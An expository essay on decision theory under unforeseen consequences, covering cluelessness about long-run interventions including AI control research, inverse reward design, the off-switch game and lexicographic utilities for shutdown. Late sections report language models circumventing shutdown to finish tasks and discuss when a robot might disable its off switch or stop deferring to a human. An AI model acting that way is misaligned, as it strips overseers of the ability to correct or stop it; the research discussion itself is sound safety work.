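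Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, assign a value directly to the unknown. In one of their examples, a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, believing that people would hunt the snakes and reduce their number. He expected a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people bred cobras to collect the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the utility was −5. The governor had been certain that he understood how the bounty would work, so he gave no weight to the chance of a surprise.

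For a person who suspects that she is missing something, the value of an action $a$ becomes

$$V(a) = \xi(a)\, v^* + (1 - \xi(a)) \times \text{value of the known prospects}$$

Here $\xi(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads to something the patient can't foresee, and $v^*$ is the value she gives to such a surprise. Suppose she hasn't heard about the loss of balance but gives the new drug a 10% chance of some surprise. The drug's known prospects are worth 0.60, so its overall value is $0.1v^* + 0.54$. She compares it with a standard treatment that doctors understand completely.

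| Value of a surprise ($v^*$) | Value of the new drug | Better choice if the standard treatment is worth 0.55 | Better choice if it is worth 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.26 | standard | standard |
| 0 | 0.54 | standard, just | standard |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | new drug | standard |
| 2 | 0.74 | new drug | new drug |

The new drug's known prospects are worth 0.6, so if she considered only those, she would choose it over a treatment worth 0.55 and reject it for one worth 0.65. With a $v^*$ of 0, she would be cautious and reject the drug even for the treatment worth 0.55, and with a $v^*$ of 2, she would explore and choose the drug even over the one worth 0.65. With a $v^*$ of 0.6, the extra term has no effect because it matches the value of the known prospects.

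A surprise worth 2 would be better than a cure, which is possible because Halpern and colleagues include later decisions in the value of an action, and a surprise might lead to a better drug. That value is easier to justify for a research hospital with thousands of future patients than for the one patient who takes the risk. Halpern and colleagues also point out that trying something new is attractive mainly when the known options are poor. If the standard treatment were worth 0.90, $v^*$ would have to exceed 3.6 before she should try the new drug.

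Caution has a drawback too, because people who avoid surprises may never correct their mistakes. *Unintended Consequences* also describes an imaginary tribe that prays before dawn every day to make the sun rise. The sun always rises, so nobody finds out that the prayer is unnecessary. With drugs, experience can reduce the chance of a surprise. Suppose a hundred people have taken the new drug, sixty were cured, and there were no surprises. The chance of a surprise is then about 1% by De Morgan's rule, so even a $v^*$ of −8 lowers the drug's value only to 0.51.

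### Where the placeholder could come from

Halpern and colleagues describe $v^*$ as the person's "best guess" but give no method for finding it. A standard gamble won't work, because nobody can tell the patient what she would be gambling on. She might still name a number, but it would probably reflect her mood or a medical scandal she had recently read about.

Past surprises are a better source. A drug regulator could collect the effects that doctors discovered only after earlier drugs went on sale, have patients value them, and take the average. The regulator would have to decide which earlier drugs resemble the new one, as the would-be parent had to decide which parents resembled her. One disaster can also dominate the average. Nine surprises worth 0 and one worth −8 average −0.8, but changing the −8 to −80 lowers the average to −8. Some actions, such as those that affect the whole future,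 have no comparable record of past surprises.

In 1999, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed for contract theory that people assign a probability to unforeseen events and a probability distribution to what they would gain or lose from them. This makes sense if people can foresee how well they might fare without foreseeing why. The patient knows that the drug could leave her anywhere between dead and fully recovered, but she may have no idea how likely each result is.

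In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter find a similar gap in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that considers a very wide range of hypotheses about its environment. Some of these hypotheses predict the future only up to a certain point, so some of the probability is missing. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, which suggests a utility for it. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance, and they calculate expected utilities with methods designed for imprecise probabilities.

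The patient could set limits instead of giving a single value. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) add a "residual state" to the decision table for everything the person hasn't listed. They give it a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to one. The person then states the least and the most by which one option could be better than the other in that state.

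Suppose the standard treatment is worth 0.55 under every known possibility. If cure and no cure have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the new drug's expected utility is 0.05 higher. Suppose also that the residual state has a weight of 0.1.

| How much better the standard treatment could be in the residual state | After weighting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.3 | −0.10 to 0.03 | new drug |
| 1 to 8 | 0.10 to 0.80 | standard |
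| −1 to 8 | −0.10 to 0.80 | neither ranks above the other |

The second row illustrates the precautionary principle, which favours the option less exposed to bad surprises. In the third row, a surprise could favour either treatment, and a lead of 0.05 isn't enough to decide between them.

Minimax regret still gives an answer in that row. With the new drug, the largest weighted regret is 0.80, from the residual state. With the standard treatment it is 0.27, from missing a cure, so the patient should choose the standard treatment. But this depends on the upper limit of 8. If the limit were below 2.7, she should choose the new drug. She has to set a limit on how bad a surprise could be instead of estimating how bad it would be on average, and a high enough limit would rule out every new drug.

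Dominitz and Manski concede that people may also find it hard to give the residual state a weight. They plan to ask real decision makers for such weights and see whether those people find them useful.

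## The long-run future: comparing actions with consequences nobody has conceived

The patient deciding about a new drug had to consider surprises only in her own body and lifetime, but someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, however distant in space or time, has no such limit. Suppose this person is choosing between donating to malaria nets and to research on the risks of AI. Either choice could affect which governments, technologies and values last for centuries, and nobody has thought of most of the ways this could happen. A donor in the Middle Ages with the same aim might have paid to spread Christianity and never thought that speeding up science could matter far more.

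Philosophers call someone clueless who can't tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. Some cluelessness looks harmless. Driving to work instead of walking changes the traffic, which may affect which couples meet and which children they have, but there is no reason to expect those effects to be better either way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls cluelessness complex when some reasons suggest that one action would have better unforeseeable effects, other reasons favor the other action, and there is no clear way to weigh them against each other. The donor's choice seems to be of this kind.

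### The argument for suspending judgement

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that concern for everyone's good gives the donor no reason to prefer either option. The essay is the third of four he posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. People there usually speak of expected value, which is calculated like expected utility but with everyone's good instead of one person's preferences.

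DiGiovanni's argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) starts from a normative premise about when the donor can prefer A to B on impartial grounds. The donor needs some reason, even an informal one, to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could list every possible consequence and add them all up, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems good or follows a sensible rule of thumb, unless the donor can explain why that rule should track the consequences.

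People's picture of those consequences has two kinds of gap. First, nobody has thought of some possible futures, and DiGiovanni puts all of these into a single "catch-all" hypothesis. Second, people can name other futures but describe them very coarsely. For example, "AI systems with the wrong goals take over" covers both a future in which they turn everything within reach into paperclips and one in which they leave humans 1% of it. Finer descriptions help only up to a point, because ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of future, each of which is still vague and needs a probability and a value.

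DiGiovanni concludes that a single expected value would be arbitrary, because the donor has no more reason to choose it than many others. He replaces it with a set of expected values, one for each way of filling in the gaps that is consistent with the evidence. For interventions meant to benefit everyone, he thinks these sets are so wide that no action ranks above any other.

### Taking the difference under each function

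Imprecise probabilities work in the same way. Instead of one probability function, a person has a set of them, and each function in the set is admissible, meaning that the evidence doesn't rule it out. Suppose that action A pays for research on an AI safety technique. It is worth 10 if AI companies adopt the technique and 0 if they don't. Action B pays for malaria nets and is worth 4 either way. The evidence supports nothing more definite than a chance of adoption somewhere between 20% and 70%. At the two ends of that range, the expected values are:

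| | Adoption is 70% likely | Adoption is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| A (research) | 7 | 2 |
| B (nets) | 4 | 4 |
| A minus B | +3 | −2 |

Under DiGiovanni's rule, which resembles one that decision theorists call maximality, an action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible function. Neither A nor B is better here, and Savage's bonus test confirms that they aren't equally good either. Let C be the same research project with an extra benefit worth 1. C is ahead of B by 4 under the first function but behind by 1 under the second, so the bonus doesn't make C better than B.

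C also shows that checking whether two ranges overlap doesn't settle a comparison. C's expected value lies between 3 and 8, and A's between 2 and 7, so the ranges overlap for most of their length. But C's expected value is exactly 1 higher than A's under every function, so C is better. The donor has to calculate the difference under each function and then check whether its sign changes.

If the donor averages the two functions, the ranking of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, A is ahead by 0.5, but with 30% on the first function and 70% on the second, B is ahead by 0.5. The donor would need a reason to choose one set of weights over the other, and the evidence that left the probability open doesn't provide one. DiGiovanni admits that the precise values in his sets are arbitrary too, such as starting a range at 20% rather than 18%. He defends the sets as the least bad way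 to represent a vague state of knowledge.

### Whether work on AI control does more good than harm

DiGiovanni applies this to AI control, research on safeguards meant to prevent disasters even if an AI system has harmful goals. He divides possible long-run futures into four kinds by whose values become permanent. The table gives two of his calculations, which differ only in how good the future would be if relatively benevolent humans prevailed.

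| Whose values become permanent | Change in probability due to the work | Value, first calculation | Value, second calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have disempowered humans | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| *Net effect of the work* | | *+0.0058* | *−0.0122* |

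In both columns the work makes an AI takeover less likely, as intended. It does good overall in the first column because the benevolent human future is much better than the AI future. The work does good overall only if the benevolent human future is worth more than about 1.4, twice as much as the AI one, because only half of the probability taken from an AI takeover goes to benevolent humans.

This is a failure of what DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness, because it is unclear whether the intended result is good. He also describes failures of implementation robustness, where the work doesn't have the intended result or has other effects that outweigh it. Control research might make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover. Or it might lower that risk by 0.2 percentage points, with most of that probability going to other bad futures, such as a war with new weapons. With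 one set of values, the work is worth +0.0010 if all 0.2 points go to futures controlled by benevolent humans, and −0.0003 if only a fifth does.

DiGiovanni acknowledges that he made these numbers up, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. They show that the sign can change within ranges like his, but not that the ranges are right. He also assumes, for simplicity, that any value in one range can occur with any value in another. If some of the quantities are linked, some combinations are impossible, and the remaining differences might all have the same sign. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill think the ranges should be much narrower. They doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire.

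### Four proposed ways out

The simplest proposal is to assume that unknown effects cancel out. If the donor has no idea whether these effects favour A or B, perhaps they should count equally for both. This is reasonable for the effects of driving to work. DiGiovanni objects that the assumption can't hold for larger interventions, because learning of one new possibility would upset the balance. For example, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help dangerous ones take over. This discovery might be a sign that more bad effects remain unnoticed, or it might mean that one fewer is left to find. The remaining unknowns would cancel out only if these two adjustments were exactly equal, and nothing suggests that they are.

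The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample. DiGiovanni suggests that a liking for action may make campaigners notice a project's benefits first, while excessive caution could make others notice its dangers. We can't assume that these biases cancel out just because we don't know which is stronger.

Others rely on intuition, arguing that it only has to be slightly better than chance. Good forecasters do predict political events better than chance, even when they can't explain how. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence in favour of intuition, but the forecasters' questions are about the near future, and the answers soon become known. Nobody has checked an intuition about which action is better for the whole of the future. Being right more often than not may also not be enough, because wrong choices can lose more than right ones gain. Someone who is right 60% of the time, gaining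 1 when right and losing 2 when wrong, loses 0.2 on average.

A third approach is to look for strategies that should work however the future turns out. One is to find an obviously terrible and irreversible event that may happen soon, study its causes and try to prevent it. Work on AI control was meant to be such a strategy, but in DiGiovanni's calculations it fails in both of the ways described above. Another strategy is to postpone the decision and do more research. In the prenatal interviews, a further question could never reduce expected utility, apart from the effort of answering it, because the woman's doctor could keep the old recommendation. DiGiovanni describes a case in which this reasoning fails. A donor who studies the problem will later choose a project that is better than doing nothing. Without the study, the donor will choose one that is incomparable both with doing nothing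 and with the better-studied project. The donor therefore has no reason to prefer the better-studied project, even though it is definitely good. He calls this picture oversimplified, and it depends on the two projects being incomparable, which more research might change.

The fourth proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Malaria nets save lives within a few years, but nobody can predict their effects over the next thousand, so under bracketing the donor should buy the nets. Unlike the first proposal, bracketing doesn't assume that the distant effects add up to zero, only that they give the donor no reason to choose either way. DiGiovanni notes that someone who accepts bracketing should probably prioritize causes with near-term benefits.

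The difficulty is deciding what to set aside. Will Aldred's *Results* (2026), which reports on an essay competition about DiGiovanni's argument, describes two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor first works out whether each person gains or loses, ignores everyone for whom this is unclear, and adds up the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest group whose total gain or loss is clear. The two can disagree even with three people and two admissible functions:

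| Gain from choosing A instead of B | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +5 | −2 |
| Carla | −2 | +5 |
| All three together | +2 | +2 |

It is unclear whether Ben or Carla gains, so a bottom-up donor considers only Ann and chooses B. A top-down donor sees that the three together gain 2 under both functions, and chooses A. An entrant writing as "Impartial Partially", who shared second prize, defended the bottom-up version by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, and Ann is the only one with a definite complaint.

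The judges liked the essay but saw two problems. First, the answer may depend on how the donor identifies people. "Whoever would have done well under B" is sure to be worse off under A, even if nobody can name that person. Second, and more damaging in practice, buying malaria nets appears to be good for some people in the distant future and bad for others. If those individual effects count, the donor is again clueless about the total.

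If all four proposals fail, the donor still has other grounds for choosing. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers only reasons based on the good of everyone, and he thinks that honesty and compassion can still guide people. A donor could buy the nets out of compassion for children who are ill now, but couldn't claim that the nets do more good overall than the research. Some critics answer that the donor has to choose, so there must be a ranking. But Savage's student, torn between medicine and music, also had to choose, and that didn't give him a preference.

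### The replies of August 2026

The competition drew 76 essays, and the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) published a selection of them starting on 17 August. According to Aldred, the judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that solved the problem or decisively changed the debate. They said the essays had not changed their minds much. Their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of the argument's key points, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen.

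Some entrants rejected the normative premise. A weak chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do, so perhaps a donor can also have good reasons without consulting an idealised self. However, the premise requires only an expectation, and the chess player has one: a grandmaster would probably approve, because people have protected their kings in millions of games and seen the results. There is no such record for projects that affect the whole future, so the analogy works better for a hospital choosing between two treatments than for someone trying to improve the next million years. Still, the premise is far from secure, and DiGiovanni lists it among the parts of the argument he is most confused about.

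The winning essay was *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* by Elliott Thornley (2026). In his most interesting objection, Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities and uses DiGiovanni's own rule to argue against the conclusion that no action is ever better than another. Suppose that the probability of some event could be anything from 0 to 1. One option is worth 100 if the event happens and otherwise nothing, a second is worth 100 if it doesn't happen and otherwise nothing, and a third is worth 40 for certain. Neither of the first two is better than the sure 40 under every probability function, because each is worth almost nothing under some of them. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 50 whatever the event's probability is. The coin toss is therefore better than the sure 40 under every probability function, so it is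 the better action by DiGiovanni's rule.

To use this, a donor has to recognise which real options resemble the sure 40. As a test, Thornley proposed that someone who plans to give $5 ask whether further reflection could ever show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. If it couldn't, he argued, there is always something better than giving $5. A commenter pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as the amounts on either side, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. In the example, an option worth 50 for certain would fail the test because it is never the single best option, yet no mixture of the other two improves on it.

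Thornley also advises choosing an action that is the single best under at least one admissible function. Aldred reports that one judge thought this recommendation too weak to override other moral considerations. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development.

Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the requirement that every function agree. If 999 functions favour A and one favours B, the rule gives no ranking, but A becomes better as soon as someone removes the odd one out. Whether that function belongs in the set may depend on an arbitrary choice about where the set ends. Vinding, who shared second prize, prefers comparisons that come in degrees. One formula in his essay divides the distance between the midpoints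 of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths:

$$\text{degree} = \frac{m_A - m_B}{h_A + h_B}$$

In the example of research and nets, A's value ranges from 2 to 7, with a midpoint of 4.5 and a half-width of 2.5, while B is worth exactly 4. The formula favours A to a degree of 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. This would give the donor some guidance where DiGiovanni's rule gives none, but it is easily reversed. If the chance of adoption were between 10% and 60% instead of between 20% and 70%, A's midpoint would fall to 3.5 and the formula would favour B to the same degree. One judge similarly complained that the edges of the set are too blurred for anyone to calculate even a degree.

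The formula also depends only on the ranges. It favours C over A to a degree of 0.2, the same as A over B, although C is better than A under every function and A is better than B under only some. A judge suggested using the midpoint of the differences instead, which would compare the options under the same function, but noted that this can produce circular rankings.

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler (2026) asks at what point best guesses stop being usable. His story starts with a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Almost anyone who thinks extinction would be bad can justify not pressing it. The next case is stopping a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone. If left alone, the AI would probably succeed, but there is a small chance that humanity would survive and be better prepared for later dangers. Side effects like this matter more as the cases become more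 realistic. In a later case, trying to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously might make the government more ready to retaliate, or draw attention away from AI. A justified preference becomes arbitrary somewhere in this series, but it is not obvious at which step.

One commenter objected that the first case is easy only because Buhler includes the long-run consequences in the button's description, and that nobody would know what to do with a real button merely labeled "guaranteed catastrophe". Buhler answered with the second case, in which the outcome is likely but not guaranteed.

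DiGiovanni considers a comparison unjustified once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. He thinks ordinary decisions pass this test because people understand the mechanisms involved and have seldom discovered that they had mistaken good for bad or bad for good. People can still disagree about whether a given decision passes, but that doesn't refute the test, since other decisions can clearly pass or clearly fail. However, DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every real choice between large interventions, and his figures for AI control illustrate only one of them. To refute that conclusion, a critic needs just one realistic pair of actions for which every defensible way of filling in the details favours the same action. Buhler thinks looking for such a pair is the most promising way to reply, although his essay doesn't try to supply one.

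## A robot on unfamiliar terrain: acting on an objective that left something out

Unlike the donor, who knew that the list of possible futures was incomplete, people who program machines often discover a gap in their list only after the machine has acted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to drive itself to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises driving on grass. The robot then comes to some lava. Its software can only classify ground as grass, dirt or target, so it gives the lava a meaningless label and an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into it. Alice would have penalised lava heavily, but it never occurred to her that the robot might meet any.

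Alice can't foresee every kind of ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat her reward function as evidence of what she wants, rather than a definition of it. The function is good evidence for the kinds of ground she had in mind when she wrote it, and weak evidence for everything else.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the training environment. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the reward function Alice wrote and $w$ one that she might have intended. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ count what the robot meets in training when it follows $\tilde{w}$, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. The intended reward for that behaviour is a weighted sum of the counts, $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$. Then

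$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees what Alice wrote, and a higher $\beta$ means she is better at designing rewards. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. The fraction is therefore the probability that she would write the one she did if she wanted $w$. If she could have written only two reward functions, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula.

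Suppose the training ground has two routes to the target, a four-step shortcut over grass and a six-step detour over dirt. Alice could write a function that avoids grass, which sends the robot on the detour, or one that ignores grass, which sends it over the shortcut. She writes the first. If each step costs her 1 and each step on grass costs her 2 more, the detour is worth −6 to her and the shortcut −12. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she would write the grass-avoiding function is

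$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6} + e^{-12}} \approx 0.998$$

If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −4 and the probability is only 0.12. Starting from even odds, the robot should now put the chance that she minds grass at 89%.

Neither route contains lava, so a lava penalty of 100 would leave both probabilities unchanged. The robot has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, which is right because Alice would have written the same function whatever she thought of lava.

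Calculating $Z(w)$ is slow because the robot has to work out its best route for every function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One sums over a random sample of those functions. The other treats Alice as though she had demonstrated the training route herself $\beta$ times, so a better designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst case

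Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected reward, because it can replace all the candidate reward functions with their average. Suppose each step is worth −1, and a step on unfamiliar ground could add −20, 0 or +20 with equal probability, for an average of zero. A four-step route with one unfamiliar step then has an expected value of −4, while a familiar six-step route is worth −6, so the robot takes the shorter route and drives into the lava.

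Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidate functions and choose the route $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case is −24 for the short route and −6 for the familiar one, so the robot takes the familiar one. A more pessimistic prior, with an average below −2 for the unfamiliar step, would also have kept the robot out of the lava. But Alice would then have to estimate how bad unforeseen things are on average, which was also the difficulty with the patient's $v^*$ for an unforeseen side effect.

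The worst-case rule also has a flaw, which is that adding a constant to one candidate utility function can reverse the robot's choice, even though this change is harmless in expected utility theory. Suppose route X is worth 5 under one candidate function and 1 under another, while route Y is worth 4 and 3. The robot chooses Y, which has the better worst case. Now add 10 to every value under the second function. Y still beats X by 2 under that function, but the worst cases are now 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot switches to X.

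The designer therefore has to give all the candidate functions a common zero point. If the starting position is worth zero under every function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If average conditions in training are worth zero, it looks for routes like those from training. The second option worked best in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their test maps and the training map.

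The experiments used simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the cautious robot could detect lava but had no information about its reward. It reliably avoided the lava and did much better than a robot that took the written reward function literally. In another version, two sensors had agreed throughout training, but in testing one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

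The last version had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked well when the reward was fitted directly to those measurements. Both robots did much worse when software first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the software was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

These were small artificial worlds. The method can find the intended reward only if something close to it is among the candidates. If the robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would match what Alice wanted. The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, so it would take the same detour around an unfamiliar cell that held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

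### What a human veto is worth

A year earlier, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed when a robot has reason to ask. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the human knows whether the action is good, she will allow it in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth

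$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The gain of 4 is the value of information, which the prenatal-testing algorithm used to choose its questions. Here the information comes from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly the best option if the human always decides correctly and the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot that maximises the human's utility therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a separate rule against disabling it. It has no such reason if the switch-off is unrelated to the action's value, as when lightning cuts the power.

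It also weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5. The table gives the gain from waiting for several error rates and several probabilities the robot might assign to the action being good.

| Human's error rate | Robot's probability is 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

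With these payoffs, waiting is better exactly when the human's error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the action is bad. Sometimes the robot should go ahead without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation can mislead an overconfident robot. If it puts the chance of a good action at 95% when the evidence supports only 60%, it will act without waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time, and will get 2 on average instead of the 5 it would get by waiting.

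In their own model, the human errs less often when more is at stake. The robot's estimate of the action's utility follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

$E[\pi']$ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's utility, and $P(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's utility, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

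$\Delta$ rises with $\sigma^2$, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced how much good it did, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. If it could learn about the action elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

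### Several utility functions at once

The off-switch game gives the human a single utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that a safe system has to allow for several utility functions.

Benavoli and colleagues first rebuilt the game with a robot that learns the human's utilities from her comparisons between options. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred to her. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. The researchers also show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities will never ask, even if she is never wrong.

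Their second argument concerns incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equal. A set of utility functions can represent them. The numbers here come from one of their examples:

| Option | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| B | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| C | 9.10 | 8.88 |

B is better than A because it scores higher on both functions. B and C are unranked because each scores higher than the other on one function. DiGiovanni's sets for the long-run future represented uncertainty about what would happen, whereas these two functions represent different things the person values.

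A choice rule then has to determine which options are acceptable. One rule keeps every option that no other option beats on all the utility functions. Another keeps only options that rank highest on at least one function. If three options have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under two utility functions, the first rule keeps all three and the second drops the compromise, (4, 4).

Benavoli and colleagues think that trouble starts when people have to choose between options they can't rank. One of their examples is an employee of an online shop who decides on refunds with an AI assistant's help. Suppose an immediate refund is better than an inspection by 3 for the customer's goodwill and worse by 2 for the shop's finances. If the employee must pick one, she may weigh the two considerations in her head. With a weight of $w$ on goodwill, she prefers the refund when

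$$3w - 2(1 - w) > 0$$

which means a weight above 40%. If her weight is 50% on Monday and 30% on Friday, she will reverse her choice. An assistant that assumes she has only one utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake. If it is also certain that it knows this function, it will conclude that it should stop consulting her, although she has made no mistake.

The remedy is to let the human answer that she can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, for a robot that allows such answers, deferring to a rational human is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by every utility function. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, although they regard the two as essentially the same. With a single utility function, deferring to a rational human was always optimal for an uncertain robot, but with several, acting without her may also be acceptable.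 A designer who wants the robot to defer would therefore have to add a rule that it defers when the options are unranked.

### Values that cannot be traded off

The third argument is about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which Schlatter and others told language models that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish the tasks.

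A robot should get a utility bonus for following its current instruction, whether that is to shut down or to carry on. If the bonus were for being off, the robot might try to cause its own shutdown. The bonus must also be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If obeying is worth 100 and each task is worth up to 10, a robot with eleven tasks left could gain 110 by ignoring the instruction. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but infinity plus 3 is no greater than infinity plus 2, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

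Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. This violates the continuity axiom, under which a large enough chance of something better always compensates for a small enough risk of something worse.

Such rankings become awkward when there is any risk. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues raise this problem and reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than "do not kill" and that its consequences are easier to prepare for. But their proof assumes the robot can simply choose to obey. A real off switch may fail, and a robot that ranked obedience first might spend all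 its time testing the switch to make a failure slightly less likely.

### Whether capable AI would keep such preferences

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit anyone who has them. Savage's student could not rank medicine against music, even when medicine came with an extra hundred pounds a year. Suppose he starts with medicine and the hundred pounds. Someone offers him music instead, and he accepts, since he doesn't consider it worse. Then they offer him medicine without the hundred pounds, and he accepts for the same reason. He is now a hundred pounds a year worse off.

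He could protect himself by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. After trading medicine with the bonus for music, he would keep the music rather than accept plain medicine. He would have to remember past offers, and from then on he would behave as though he preferred music to plain medicine. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) notes Thornley's argument that exploitation does not support completeness for advanced AI. Bales suspects that it does, at least for predicting how an AI system will behave rather than how it makes decisions internally.

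The objection matters because it is part of a broader argument that highly capable AI systems will all end up maximising expected utility. If that argument is right, training might remove the preferences that Benavoli and colleagues want to build in. Bales reconstructs the argument from two premises, both of which he rejects: anyone who violates one of the four axioms is vulnerable to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss, and developers will make capable systems immune to such trades.

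Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to someone who violates continuity. The closest result is that such a person may pay the same price, say a penny, to avoid a risk no matter how small it is. The robot that keeps testing its off switch behaves this way. The payment may look foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, and Bales sees no reason to assume that AI systems will avoid it.

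It is also unclear whether developers would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Yet boards seem to manage, even under strong competitive pressure. Exploitable preferences do harm only if somebody finds and uses them, and a fraudster can still lie to a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Removing them takes effort that developers could spend on other improvements, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable if the system distinguishes outcomes finely enough.

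Bales adds that the conclusion would provide very little information even if it were true. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. All three trades are optimal if the person's utilities depend on the time, with a banana worth most after the first trade, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third, even though the trades look like a violation of transitivity. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so predicting behaviour requires knowing which utility functions are likely.

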